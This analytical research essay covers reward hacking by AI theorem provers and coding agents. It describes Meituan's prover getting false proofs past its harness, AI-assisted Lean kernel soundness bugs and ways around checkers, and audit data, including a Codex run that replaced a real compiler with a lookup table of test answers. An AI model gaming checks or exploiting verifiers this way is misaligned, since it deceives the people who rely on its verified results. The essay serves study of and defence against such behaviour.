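In the first ten steps, exploits become almost 60 times as common, but the pass rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points. Someone watching the pass rate would not notice the exploits until they were well established. Meituan's exploits may therefore have begun to spread well before step 80, and the saved model the team restarted from may already have learned some of them.

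### The test on 1,024 problems

The team compared the exploiting model at step 100 with the repaired model at step 96, using 1,024 problems from the training set. Each row of the table adds a check to those above it:

| Check | Exploiting model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The target theorem is unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The syntax tree passes | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

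By the original standard, the exploiting model was far better, with 999 accepted proofs to the repaired model's 702. But the syntax-tree check rejected 713 (71%) of the exploiting model's accepted proofs and 203 (29%) of the repaired model's. Even 29% is high, since the repaired model had just trained against this check for 16 steps.

Some of those 203 proofs could be legitimate, because a simple parser may reject a harmless macro or local instance. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also got false positives from their automatic tests of Lean problem statements. The tests flagged a division unless they could establish that the divisor wasn't zero, and they missed guarantees written in forms they didn't recognize.

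The drop from 71% to 29% doesn't show whether the parser was too strict, because training against an overly strict check would also remove harmless habits. Running the 203 proofs through SafeVerify, which has a version for Lean 4.15 according to its Reservoir page, would be a better test. If a proof passed SafeVerify, the parser had probably been too strict.

Even if all 203 were honest, most of the exploiting model's accepted proofs would still be invalid. In that case, the syntax-tree check would accept only 499 of every 702 honest proofs. If it treated the exploiting model's honest proofs the same way, the 286 that passed would imply a total of

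$$286 \times \frac{702}{499} \approx 402$$

That leaves 597 invalid proofs out of 999, or 60%.

More likely, many of the 203 were leftover exploits. The restart from step 80 is one reason to think so. Another is that a simple pass/fail reward does little to discourage exploits on problems the model can't solve. If every attempt at a problem is either a rejected exploit or a failed honest attempt, and both earn 0, the reward doesn't favor honest attempts over exploits.

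### The cost in honest proofs

The exploiting model produced 286 proofs that passed every check, 43% fewer than the repaired model's 499. This gap is much too large to be due to chance. But the test didn't include the model from step 80, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the exploiting model getting worse and how much from the repaired model getting better.

If a model uses an exploit on a problem that it could have solved, it loses a valid proof. Exploits can also stop the model from learning. Meituan's training method is a variant of the one used for Kevin, in which each attempt's score counts only relative to the other attempts at the same problem. When every attempt passes, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the harness compares eight attempts at a time and accepts each independently with probability 0.976 (the exploiting model's rate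 under the original checks), all eight pass 82% of the time.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a different setting. They trained a small language model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. One version of the reward depended only on whether the model gave the right decision. The model almost always did, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps, and the quality of its explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.714. When the reward also depended on the model's reasons, the quality rose to an average of 0.871.

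Meituan caught the problem early and lost about 20 training steps to it. The team also checked for altered theorems in its final evaluation. In that evaluation, the released model solved 41.5% of PutnamBench with at most 118 attempts per problem. Mistral's prover has since solved 587 of the benchmark's 672 problems, or 87%.

### Other training runs

The closest parallels come from Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier that checks whether a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model learned to write specifications for existing code, and its reward depended on whether the verifier accepted them. The model exploited this by writing specifications so weak that almost any program would meet them. The first of Meituan's patterns also targets the statement, but here the model was supposed to write the statement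 itself. The researchers added another reward to counter the weak specifications.

Later projects built in defenses from the start. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for a specification that guarantees only `true` or applies only when `false` holds. It also gives none if the model changes the program or uses `assume`, which makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. Without these rules, an empty specification that passes can earn more than a meaningful one that fails, so the model may end up writing empty ones.

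Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, go further and make cheating score worse than honest failure. Their models write programs and proofs for a fixed specification, and an audit can overrule the verifier:

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| An honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
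| A program that passes because the model altered the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

This lets training discourage exploits even on problems the model can't solve. For example, three of four attempts might be honest partial proofs that score 0.4, while the fourth assumes its conclusion and scores −2. Under the formula used in Kevin's training, each honest attempt gets a value of about 0.6 and the exploit gets −1.7, so training makes the exploit less likely. With a pass/fail reward, all four would get a value of 0.

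Mistral doesn't mention any exploits in its announcement of Leanstral 1.5. That is weak evidence that none occurred, since a product announcement is an unlikely place to report them. Mistral says that a proof in one of its two training environments is successful if it compiles, and doesn't mention any further check.

Models don't always exploit such loopholes without being trained to. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) asked two language models to translate logic problems into Lean and prove the answers. The models wrote both the statements and the proofs, so they could have changed a problem to make it easier. The study found no systematic exploitation across 303 problems, and when the models gave a definite answer, they were right 94–98% of the time.

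## Whether any search has broken Lean's proof kernel

DeepSeek's and Meituan's provers got worthless proofs past their harnesses, but neither case involved an error in Lean's proof kernel. A prover that broke the kernel would be harder to stop, because most of the stricter checks rely on it.

No published case shows a prover breaking Lean's kernel unprompted. But since July 2026, people working with AI have found several bugs that let the kernel accept false theorems. One bug allowed a false disproof of a famous conjecture, which an independent checker also accepted.

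### Three layers

What a fault permits depends on where it is:

| Layer | What a fault permits | Does an axiom check reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The proof kernel | A false theorem that later proofs can cite | No |
| Compiled code, which the tactic `native_decide` runs | A false theorem that later proofs can cite | Yes, through an extra axiom |
| Tools that report results | A pass for something Lean never proved | Sometimes |

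A fault in the reporting tools usually does the least damage. The false theorems from the `apply?` bug, for instance, never entered Lean's environment, so no other proof could use them.

### A contradiction from one string function

The kernel normally works out a calculation by following Lean's logical definitions step by step. This is slow for large calculations, so `native_decide` compiles the definitions, runs them as an ordinary program and records the answer as an axiom. This is safe only if the compiled code always agrees with the logical definitions.

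In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits described a disagreement in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. It concerned `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a function that cuts a piece out of a string. The false proof takes a string containing the words "a truly marvelous proof" and asks for the one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, far beyond the end:

1. By the logical definition, there is nothing at that position, so the piece is the empty string. Lean's ordinary evaluation proves this.
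2. The compiled code returns the entire original string. `native_decide` proves that the piece equals the whole string.
3. The empty string therefore equals a string that isn't empty, which is a contradiction.
4. Anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the bug. Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method, so it turned up in a search for bugs, not in a prover's search for reward. About 90 minutes after the report, a Lean contributor proposed a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem, and Lean's developers merged it within about three hours of the report. The disagreement took five days to fix.

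Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault. An axiom check on the false theorem lists Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, from the `native_decide` tactic. In January 2026, axiom checks listed that tactic as `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`, so a harness that searched only for those names would now miss it. A harness that accepts only the three standard axioms avoids this problem.

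A prover can create such a disagreement without finding a compiler bug. The attribute `implemented_by` makes Lean run different code in place of a definition. Hanson's Zulip thread *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (2026) gives a few lines of code in which a value is true by definition but false when compiled. `native_decide` turns this mismatch directly into a proof of `False`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that harnesses forbid the tactic or restrict it carefully.

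The compiled layer also includes Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* described a memory overflow in the runtime. If a program asked to read the largest possible number of bytes from a file, the size calculation overflowed and Lean set aside only 23 bytes. Nobody has published a false proof based on this bug, but it shows how much ordinary software people have to trust when they use `native_decide`.

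### Kernel bugs found in 2026

The January thread was mainly about a more serious exploit, which Hanson built by hand. Lean's kernel has fast built-in arithmetic for natural numbers, which can't be negative. Hanson's code gave the kernel −4,294,967,296 in place of a natural number. The kernel then accepted that this number was not at most $2^{63}-1$ and also not greater than $2^{63}-1$. Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction, and the axiom check listed only one axiom, a standard one.

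Hanson wasn't sure this counted as a soundness bug, because the code deliberately sent the kernel malformed data. Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, replied that the kernel relies on its input coming from Lean's normal building operations, and that making it safe for other input would be very hard.

In July, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting the bug required a proof file containing a malicious metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean processes the file, and that code had to run in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had simpler ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

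Three days later, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` on 28 July.

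Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The bug involves inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. In a nested inductive type, the new type appears inside another one, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. The kernel replaces the nested part with a temporary type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its components used, the parameter disappeared during the replacement, and the kernel never checked it. An attacker could use a meaningless expression as that parameter and derive a contradiction.

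Lean's ordinary translation from source text would have rejected that expression, but the exploit bypassed it by using a metaprogram to send the type directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura disagreed because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from.

Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped them search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity, which found more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies the repairs. These are the ones it describes as definite soundness problems:

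| Where the fault was | Who found it | Could it get past Comparator without a second kernel? |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined variables inside a hidden value | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
| Unused parameters of nested types | Kumar, with AI assistance | Yes |
| The module system | OpenAI's AI | No |
| Levels of types that can simplify to the level of propositions | OpenAI's AI | Yes |
| Names that clash with the kernel's own names for nested types | OpenAI's AI | No |

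Two of the five involve nested inductive types, one of the most complicated things the kernel handles. This supports the earlier prediction that errors are more likely where complexity is greater, even within the kernel.

AI-assisted discoveries of this kind seem to be public only for Lean, which attracts most of the attention because most AI provers write it. That doesn't show that the older proof assistants Rocq and Isabelle are safer. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and Böving suspects that malformed data could also fool Rocq's kernel.

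### Did a prover find any of them on its own?

The Collatz proof comes closest to a case of search breaking the kernel, but a person seems to have chosen to use the exploit. According to a comment on *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a 2026 LessWrong post, Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in the launch of a company that relies on a different proof checker.

The AI's part in it is less clear. The proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, an independent Lean kernel. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it, only a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that the two bugs were found around the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

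It is also unclear how OpenAI's AI found the bugs. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* raises the possibility that some of them first appeared as reward hacking during training. De Moura's description of a specialized cybersecurity system suggests a deliberate search instead. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how it found them.

In December 2025, Rute wrote on Zulip that AI exploitation of Lean's quirks, from inconsistent variables placed before a theorem to true soundness bugs, had been "rare so far". The discoveries of summer 2026 came later, from models that people had told to look for faults or had used to build an exploit.

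A prover optimizing for reward might not have broken the kernel yet because all the kernel exploits in the table require metaprogramming, which an ordinary attempt at a competition problem doesn't contain. By contrast, `apply?` and `Cardinal.toNat` can both appear in a legitimate attempt to finish a proof. In the sampling model from earlier, $q$ for a kernel exploit is probably close to zero.

A prover also has little need for a kernel bug if the harness accepts a simpler exploit. Meituan's model could earn a full reward by adding one false axiom. As developers close the simple loopholes, the kernel becomes a larger share of what is left to exploit, so the absence of kernel exploits under weak harnesses is weak evidence of what will happen under strict ones.

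### What the external checkers recheck

The main checkers differ in what they read and in which kernel they use:

| Checker | What it reads | Which kernel rechecks the proof | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean4checker | Lean's compiled files | Lean's own | Hanson's malformed number |
| SafeVerify | Compiled files for the submission and the original task | Lean's own | The malformed number, until a fix |
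| Comparator | Text exported from a sandbox, and a trusted statement | Lean's own, and optionally nanoda | The Collatz bug, if it used only Lean's kernel |
| nanoda | Exported text | A separate one, written in Rust | The Collatz proof, in a version one week old |

A compiled file is close to a direct copy of Lean's memory, so a checker that loads the file also loads any malformed objects inside it. Comparator converts the proof to text and reads it back in. When it converted Hanson's negative number, the text contained a positive one, and the proof no longer worked.

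SafeVerify's developer published a fix within six hours of the first post. SafeVerify was supposed to ban definitions marked `unsafe`, which Hanson's exploit needed, but it looked for them after replaying the proof, and the replay had skipped them. It now looks for them before the replay. Böving objects more broadly that any checker that loads compiled files gives an attacker a way into its memory.

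None of this helps if the kernel is wrong, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the Collatz bug could be exploited even through Comparator. A second kernel helps only if it has different bugs. Mario Carneiro is writing a kernel called lean4lean in Lean and proving it correct, but it had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from there. Carneiro's proof didn't yet cover that code, and de Moura says that trying to complete the proof would have exposed the bug.

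nanoda did check the parameters that Lean's kernel had missed. Its own bug was that it didn't verify the name of a type when a proof extracted a component from an object. The Collatz proof put an expression that the old nanoda would accept in exactly the place that Lean's kernel didn't inspect. Two independent kernels are therefore good protection against accidents, since an honest proof is very unlikely to run into both bugs at once. They are weaker protection against a search that can test its output on both.

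Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, doubts that independent checking is worth the overhead. Lean stores each proof as a large object so that other programs can recheck it, while Isabelle's design doesn't require storing proofs. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed, and he suggests that the backup checker could fail too.

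Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes that OpenAI's AI found in Lean's kernel. This answers Paulson's factual point well, although these were test cases from a bug hunt. Nobody has yet described an independent kernel catching a false proof that someone had presented as real.

Lean's developers have since added more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command in Lean 4.35.0, `lake check --paranoid`, that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent, under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False` unless that set theory is inconsistent.

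The guarantee has gaps. The official kernel checked the consistency proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have made it accept a flawed proof. con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, where the string bug occurred. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug would then have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed.

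Checking a proof with more kernels cannot reveal that its theorem statement is misleading. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis replaced "the primes add up to the target" with a condition based on such a subtraction, and the primes 3 and 3 then satisfied it for every even target from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks on the public Comparator site accepted the proof. In a separate test of 999,998 targets, 3 + 3 equalled only one of them.

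In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny compares the checks on six small trick files. An axiom check caught two of the tricks, and a replay through the kernel caught one. The other three passed every automatic check and were revealed only by reading the statement and its definitions.

### Audits of published AI proofs

If provers had been exploiting Lean on a large scale, audits of their published proofs should show it. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) examined 635 proofs of miniF2F problems, 438 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by Kimina-Prover-72B. It found no `sorry` and no extra axioms except those that come from trusting the compiler. When those axioms were disallowed too, all of DeepSeek's proofs still passed, but 11 of Kimina's (5.6%) failed because they used `native_decide`. Using that tactic isn't an exploit, and nothing suggests that these 11 proofs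 are false.

The 635 proofs aren't a random sample of what the models wrote, so finding no cases among them doesn't put the true rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, as it would for a random sample. DeepSeek had already removed the false `apply?` proof from its files, which is presumably why Yang and colleagues found 438 and not 439. Their result is good evidence that the current files are clean, but much weaker evidence of how often the model produced exploits.

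They also intended to audit Goedel-Prover-V2, but its "released proofs" for miniF2F were the problem statements with `sorry` in place of each proof, so there was nothing to check.

Vamshi and Yang avoided this selection by generating the proofs themselves. They ran three provers on four benchmarks and performed an axiom check on every proof that compiled. The only false proofs were the ones that DeepSeek's small model wrote for PutnamBench, and tree search produced more of them than repeated sampling did:

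| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems "solved" before the audit | Removed by the audit | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Repeated sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Vamshi and Yang's tree search explores proof plans written in ordinary language. Each plan's score is the sum of a language model's rating and the share of proof attempts that the harness accepts, so accepting a false proof raises the score of the plan behind it. Vamshi and Yang nevertheless decline to attribute the larger counts to the search, and they ran each PutnamBench setting only once.

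The same model sometimes wrote similar proofs for miniF2F and for two sets of physics problems, but none compiled with a hidden `sorry`. On one physics set, it wrote such proofs for only one of 200 problems. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model didn't know the physics library well enough to build the rest of the exploit.

They call for "kernel-level" auditing, but the term is a little misleading because an axiom check relies on the kernel's verdict and so would have missed the Collatz bug. Neither audit reports rechecking proofs with an independent kernel. Searching the proofs for metaprogramming would be an easy extra precaution, since all the kernel exploits of 2026 needed it.

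Even the basic checks are incomplete for the largest recent collection. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to judging claims of Lean verification, points out that for about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically tested the rest, though the guide gives no reason to expect failures.

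### A bet on the next false proof

In the LessWrong post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, two specialists, Max and Thomas, make a $256 bet on whether an AI-generated proof will fool experts within a year. To count, the proof has to pass Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers have to examine it, and the flaw has to stay hidden for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be either a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. The Collatz proof wouldn't have qualified, because anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see the cheat.

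Max bets that it will happen, because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat and developers increasingly train models on Lean. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, also expects more kernel bugs and more cheating models but thinks experts would find the flaw in time. Exploits tend to be brittle. For example, if you write the bad type from the Collatz proof as ordinary source text, Lean reports an error before it reaches the kernel. Comparator's exported text also can't run code, so people can inspect a suspicious proof safely.

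Thomas worries most about size, because a small exploit is much harder to find in an enormous proof. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the mathematician behind Xena could compile it only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Another Lean project has passed 50 million lines. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to projects of this size, so the largest proofs are the hardest to recheck as well as to read.

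## How often exploits occur and how the rate changes with search

Published exploit rates range from 0.2% to more than 70%. The table lists the rates from the earlier cases and two additional audits. *EvilGenie* gave three commercial coding agents programming problems in a folder where they could read and change the tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating.

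| Case | Rate | Share of what | Kind of search | What counted as an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on RE-Bench | 30% | 128 runs | Single agent | Any reward hacking METR found |
| o3 on HCAST | 0.7% | 1,087 runs | Single agent | Any reward hacking METR found |
| Three agents in *EvilGenie*, clear problems | 1.1% | 435 runs | Single agent | Answers copied from the tests, or edited tests |
| Five models on SWE-bench Verified (NIST) | 0.2% | 2,490 runs | Single agent | Code that passes the tests but clearly doesn't fix the bug |
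| Several models on CVE-Bench (NIST) | 4.8% | Logs from 15 hacking tasks | Single agent | Crashing a server without using the intended flaw |
| CUDA-L1 | 32.8% | 250 selected programs | Reinforcement learning | Work in an unmeasured queue |
| SOL-ExecBench | 14.5% | About 4,060 submissions | Agents in rounds | Anything the harness or a reviewing model rejected |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on miniF2F | 0.2% | 439 released proofs | Training and repeated sampling | A theorem missing from the compiled file |
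| DeepSeek's small model on PutnamBench | 43% | 44 "solved" problems | Tree search | A hidden `sorry` |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, exploiting model | 71% | 999 proofs that passed the old checks | Reinforcement learning | Anything the syntax-tree check rejected |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, repaired model | 29% | 702 proofs that passed the old checks | Reinforcement learning | Anything the syntax-tree check rejected |

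The AI Scientist, the AI CUDA Engineer and AlphaEvolve have no row because their developers published no counts.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

The percentages have different denominators. The 43% for DeepSeek's small model is 19 false proofs out of 44 apparent solutions. Those 19 are about 3% of the roughly 660 problems the model tried. They are about 0.02% of all attempts if each false proof turned up only once and the search used all 128 attempts on every problem.

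Pooling results also hides differences between models. NIST's pooled exploit rate was 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. All five exploits came from OpenAI's o4-mini, whose own rate was 1%.

The measured rate depends just as much on how an exploit is defined. In *EvilGenie*, Anthropic's Claude Code copied answers from the tests in 2.1% of its runs on clear problems. In another 20.7%, it wrote what the study calls heuristic solutions, such as a program that solves small cases correctly and prints 0 for all large ones. Counting these as exploits would raise its rate to 22.8%.

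Most audits also miss some exploits. CAISI's tool uses language models to read each log and rate their confidence that the agent cheated, and NIST reported only cases with an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10. People then checked every reported success, so the figures are good lower bounds. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. For example, all five models sometimes edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the harness restores the originals before scoring. With a weaker harness, some of these attempts would have succeeded without any change in the agents' behavior.

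Publication biases the apparent exploit rate in both directions. Several of these cases became known because something had gone badly wrong, which makes exploits look more common than they are. Researchers also exclude exploits without reporting how many there were, which makes them look rarer. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more than 8,000 agents on 12 difficult tasks. They excluded runs that reached a known exploit on two GPU kernel tasks but didn't report how many. That was reasonable for a study of how best to use computing power, but the experiment therefore provides no exploit rate.

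Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these difficulties. *EvilGenie* also contains nine ambiguous problems, whose tests reject some correct answers. One asks for a pair of numbers, and for one input any positive whole number paired with 1 is correct. The test accepts only 20250126 and 1, which nobody could work out from the problem. The three agents copied answers from the tests in 9 of 27 runs on the ambiguous problems (33%), compared with 5 exploits in 435 runs on the clear ones (about 1%). The sample of nine problems is small, but the large difference supports the prediction that exploits appear mainly where honest solutions fail.

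### From 10 search steps to 100

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier version of *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), directly measured how reward hacking changes as a search continues. Three language models worked on 43 GPU kernel tasks from KernelBench and 10 problems from ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests on tasks such as scheduling and packing. Each run was a tree search of 100 steps.

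The agents saw only a public score, while the researchers also computed a private one. For a GPU kernel, the public score was its speedup when run alone, and the private score was its speedup inside a program that trains a whole neural network. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if the public speedup was above 1 but the private one wasn't, or if the private test failed. By this measure, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones were hacks.

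These percentages are much higher than the rate of checker exploits. They include some exploits, such as switching off calculations that training needs, but also legitimate GPU kernels that run faster in isolation but don't speed up training. Measurement noise raises the percentages further. If a kernel really speeds up training by 0.5% and the measurement has a typical random error of 1%, it will appear to give no speedup about 31% of the time. On ALE-Bench, the public score used only some of the test cases, so a hack there was ordinary overfitting, in which a program does better on those cases than on the rest.

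The change over time is more informative because the definition stays the same. On KernelBench, the figure rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Zhao and colleagues describe this figure both as the share of tasks with a public gain but no real gain and as the difference between the public and real success rates. The two values should usually be close. The 73.8% must be a different measure, because those runs also lasted 100 steps.

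The earlier model of independent attempts can be fitted to the first figure. If each step has the same chance $q$ of producing a hack, then

$$1-(1-q)^{10}=0.264 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx 0.030$$

$$1-(1-0.030)^{100}\approx 0.95$$

The model predicts 95% at step 100, far above the measured 57.8%, because hacking grew more slowly over time. Among tasks without a hack at step 10, the measured rise implies that the chance of a first hack was only about 0.6% per step over the next 90 steps, a fifth of the initial rate.

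Differences between tasks could explain this. The tasks that are easy to hack go first, and the later steps work on what is left. Two versions of this idea match both measurements. In one, 58% of the tasks have a 5.9% chance of a hack at each step, and the rest can't be hacked at all. In the other, the rate varies smoothly between tasks (following a gamma distribution), which gives

$$P(\text{hack by step } n)=1-\left(1+\frac{n}{5.27}\right)^{-0.288}$$

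| | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate on every task | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| Some tasks impossible to hack | 26% | 58% | 58% |
| Rates vary smoothly | 26% | 58% | 78% |
| Measured | 26.4% | 57.8% | Not measured |

Both versions have two adjustable numbers and only two measurements to match, so the good fit is not evidence for either. A longer search could distinguish them, because their predictions differ by 20 percentage points at 1,000 steps.

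Repeated attempts at the same tasks give better evidence that some tasks are easier to hack than others. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to cheat on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with three attempts at each. The attempts succeeded 39.2% of the time. If all the tasks were equally easy to hack, at least one attempt would have succeeded on 78% of them, but the actual figure was 55.8%. CAISI saw a similar pattern on CVE-Bench, where several models found loopholes in the same few tasks.

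Task differences are probably not the whole explanation, since Zhao and colleagues' steps aren't independent. The search builds on its best earlier candidates, and a real improvement can replace a hack. The figure can also rise without any change in the agents' behavior. If 40% of runs had a public gain at step 10 and 88% had one at step 100, and about two thirds of the gains were false at both steps, the result would be almost exactly the measured rise. Zhao and colleagues instead suggest that legitimate gains come early and that later steps increasingly find hacks. Legitimate progress does tend to slow down. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the best of 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement reached with about 100 agents. We'd need the number of runs with real gains at each step to separate the two explanations.

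Zhao and colleagues also had the agent review its own search history for signs of hacking. Reviewing after a random 15% of steps lowered the KernelBench rate from 78.5% to 61.5%, but the rate was 81.6% with reviews after 10% of steps and 79.9% with reviews after 20%. There is no obvious reason why only 15% would help, so the improvement is probably partly luck. Reviewing after every gain in the public score lowered the KernelBench rate to 59.1% but raised the ALE-Bench rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

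### Longer searches on larger programs

The main SpecBench study gives agents much larger jobs. They have to write 30 programs from scratch, from a reader for a common data format to an operating system. The agents can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

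More search had no consistent effect on this gap. The gap never disappeared, and it grew in the later steps for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. With a strategy that always keeps the best program found so far, the typical gap changed little.

One run shows how selection can favor an exploit. Codex had to write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions for a processor. At one point the search had a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, Codex compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The new "compiler" only looked up answers in this table, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search chose it over the real compiler because its visible score was higher.

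Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. In one database program, each type of query passed its own test, but a query that combined them failed because the parts of the program didn't share information about the tables. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The visible tests rewarded this poor engineering, but it isn't much like cheating.

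A gap can appear even without optimization against the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built against a different set of tests for another project. It had a gap of 14.5 percentage points, mostly because it accepted invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. Agents that worked on SpecBench's own compiler task had a median gap of 55 points, so 14.5 points is a rough estimate of how much of that gap could arise without optimization against these tests.

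Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler. More tests help if the agent can do the work and only lacks a reason to do it. If the task is too hard, they add requirements that the agent can't meet honestly.

Simple selection gives mixed results too. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that control robots, using a checker with deliberate errors to choose among $N$ proposed actions. Raising $N$ from 1 to 75 increased the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. A perfect checker would have raised it to 49.8%. In one group of tasks about human safety, however, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% between $N=30$ and $N=75$. That group was selected because it showed a strong effect, so the small overall improvement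 is a better guide to the typical result.

### When better agents hacked less

Weco AI, the company behind SpecBench, found in a second study that reward hacking fell as an AI system improved its own research agent. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly rewrite another's code. Over eight days it proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept the seven that improved the second agent's results. The second agent's language model stayed the same, so any change came from the code around the model.

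Srikanth and colleagues then tested several versions on GPU kernels, which had played no part in the selection. They again compared the speedup of a kernel alone with its effect on training, using 38 combinations of a kernel and a neural network:

| Agent | Reward hacking rate | Approximate count out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 21 |
| After 47 proposed rewrites | 39% | 15 |
| After 85 proposed rewrites | 32% | 12 |
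| Built by people over two years | 39% | 15 |

This is consistent with the growth from 26.4% to 57.8%, because the two studies increased different things. Zhao and colleagues ran the search for longer against a visible score. Srikanth and colleagues changed the agent and kept only rewrites that did better on hidden data, which is a better measure to optimize. A rewrite that improved only the visible score would usually have been rejected, so the selection worked against hacking.

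The evidence is also limited. The drop from 55% to 32% is a difference of about nine combinations, and the combinations aren't independent, because the same GPU kernel appears with more than one network. The final agent leads the human-built one by only about three combinations. All the discovered agents in the table come from a single run of the rewriting process.

Srikanth and colleagues didn't determine which changes to the agent caused the drop. The final agent reminds the model in every coding prompt that hidden data will decide its score, which may help. It also divides its effort among five strategies, whereas the original agent always built on its highest-scoring candidate, so a successful hack would be passed on to later candidates. A third change, a penalty for unusually high scores, can't have helped in the other tests the team examined, because it never changed which candidate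 the agent chose.

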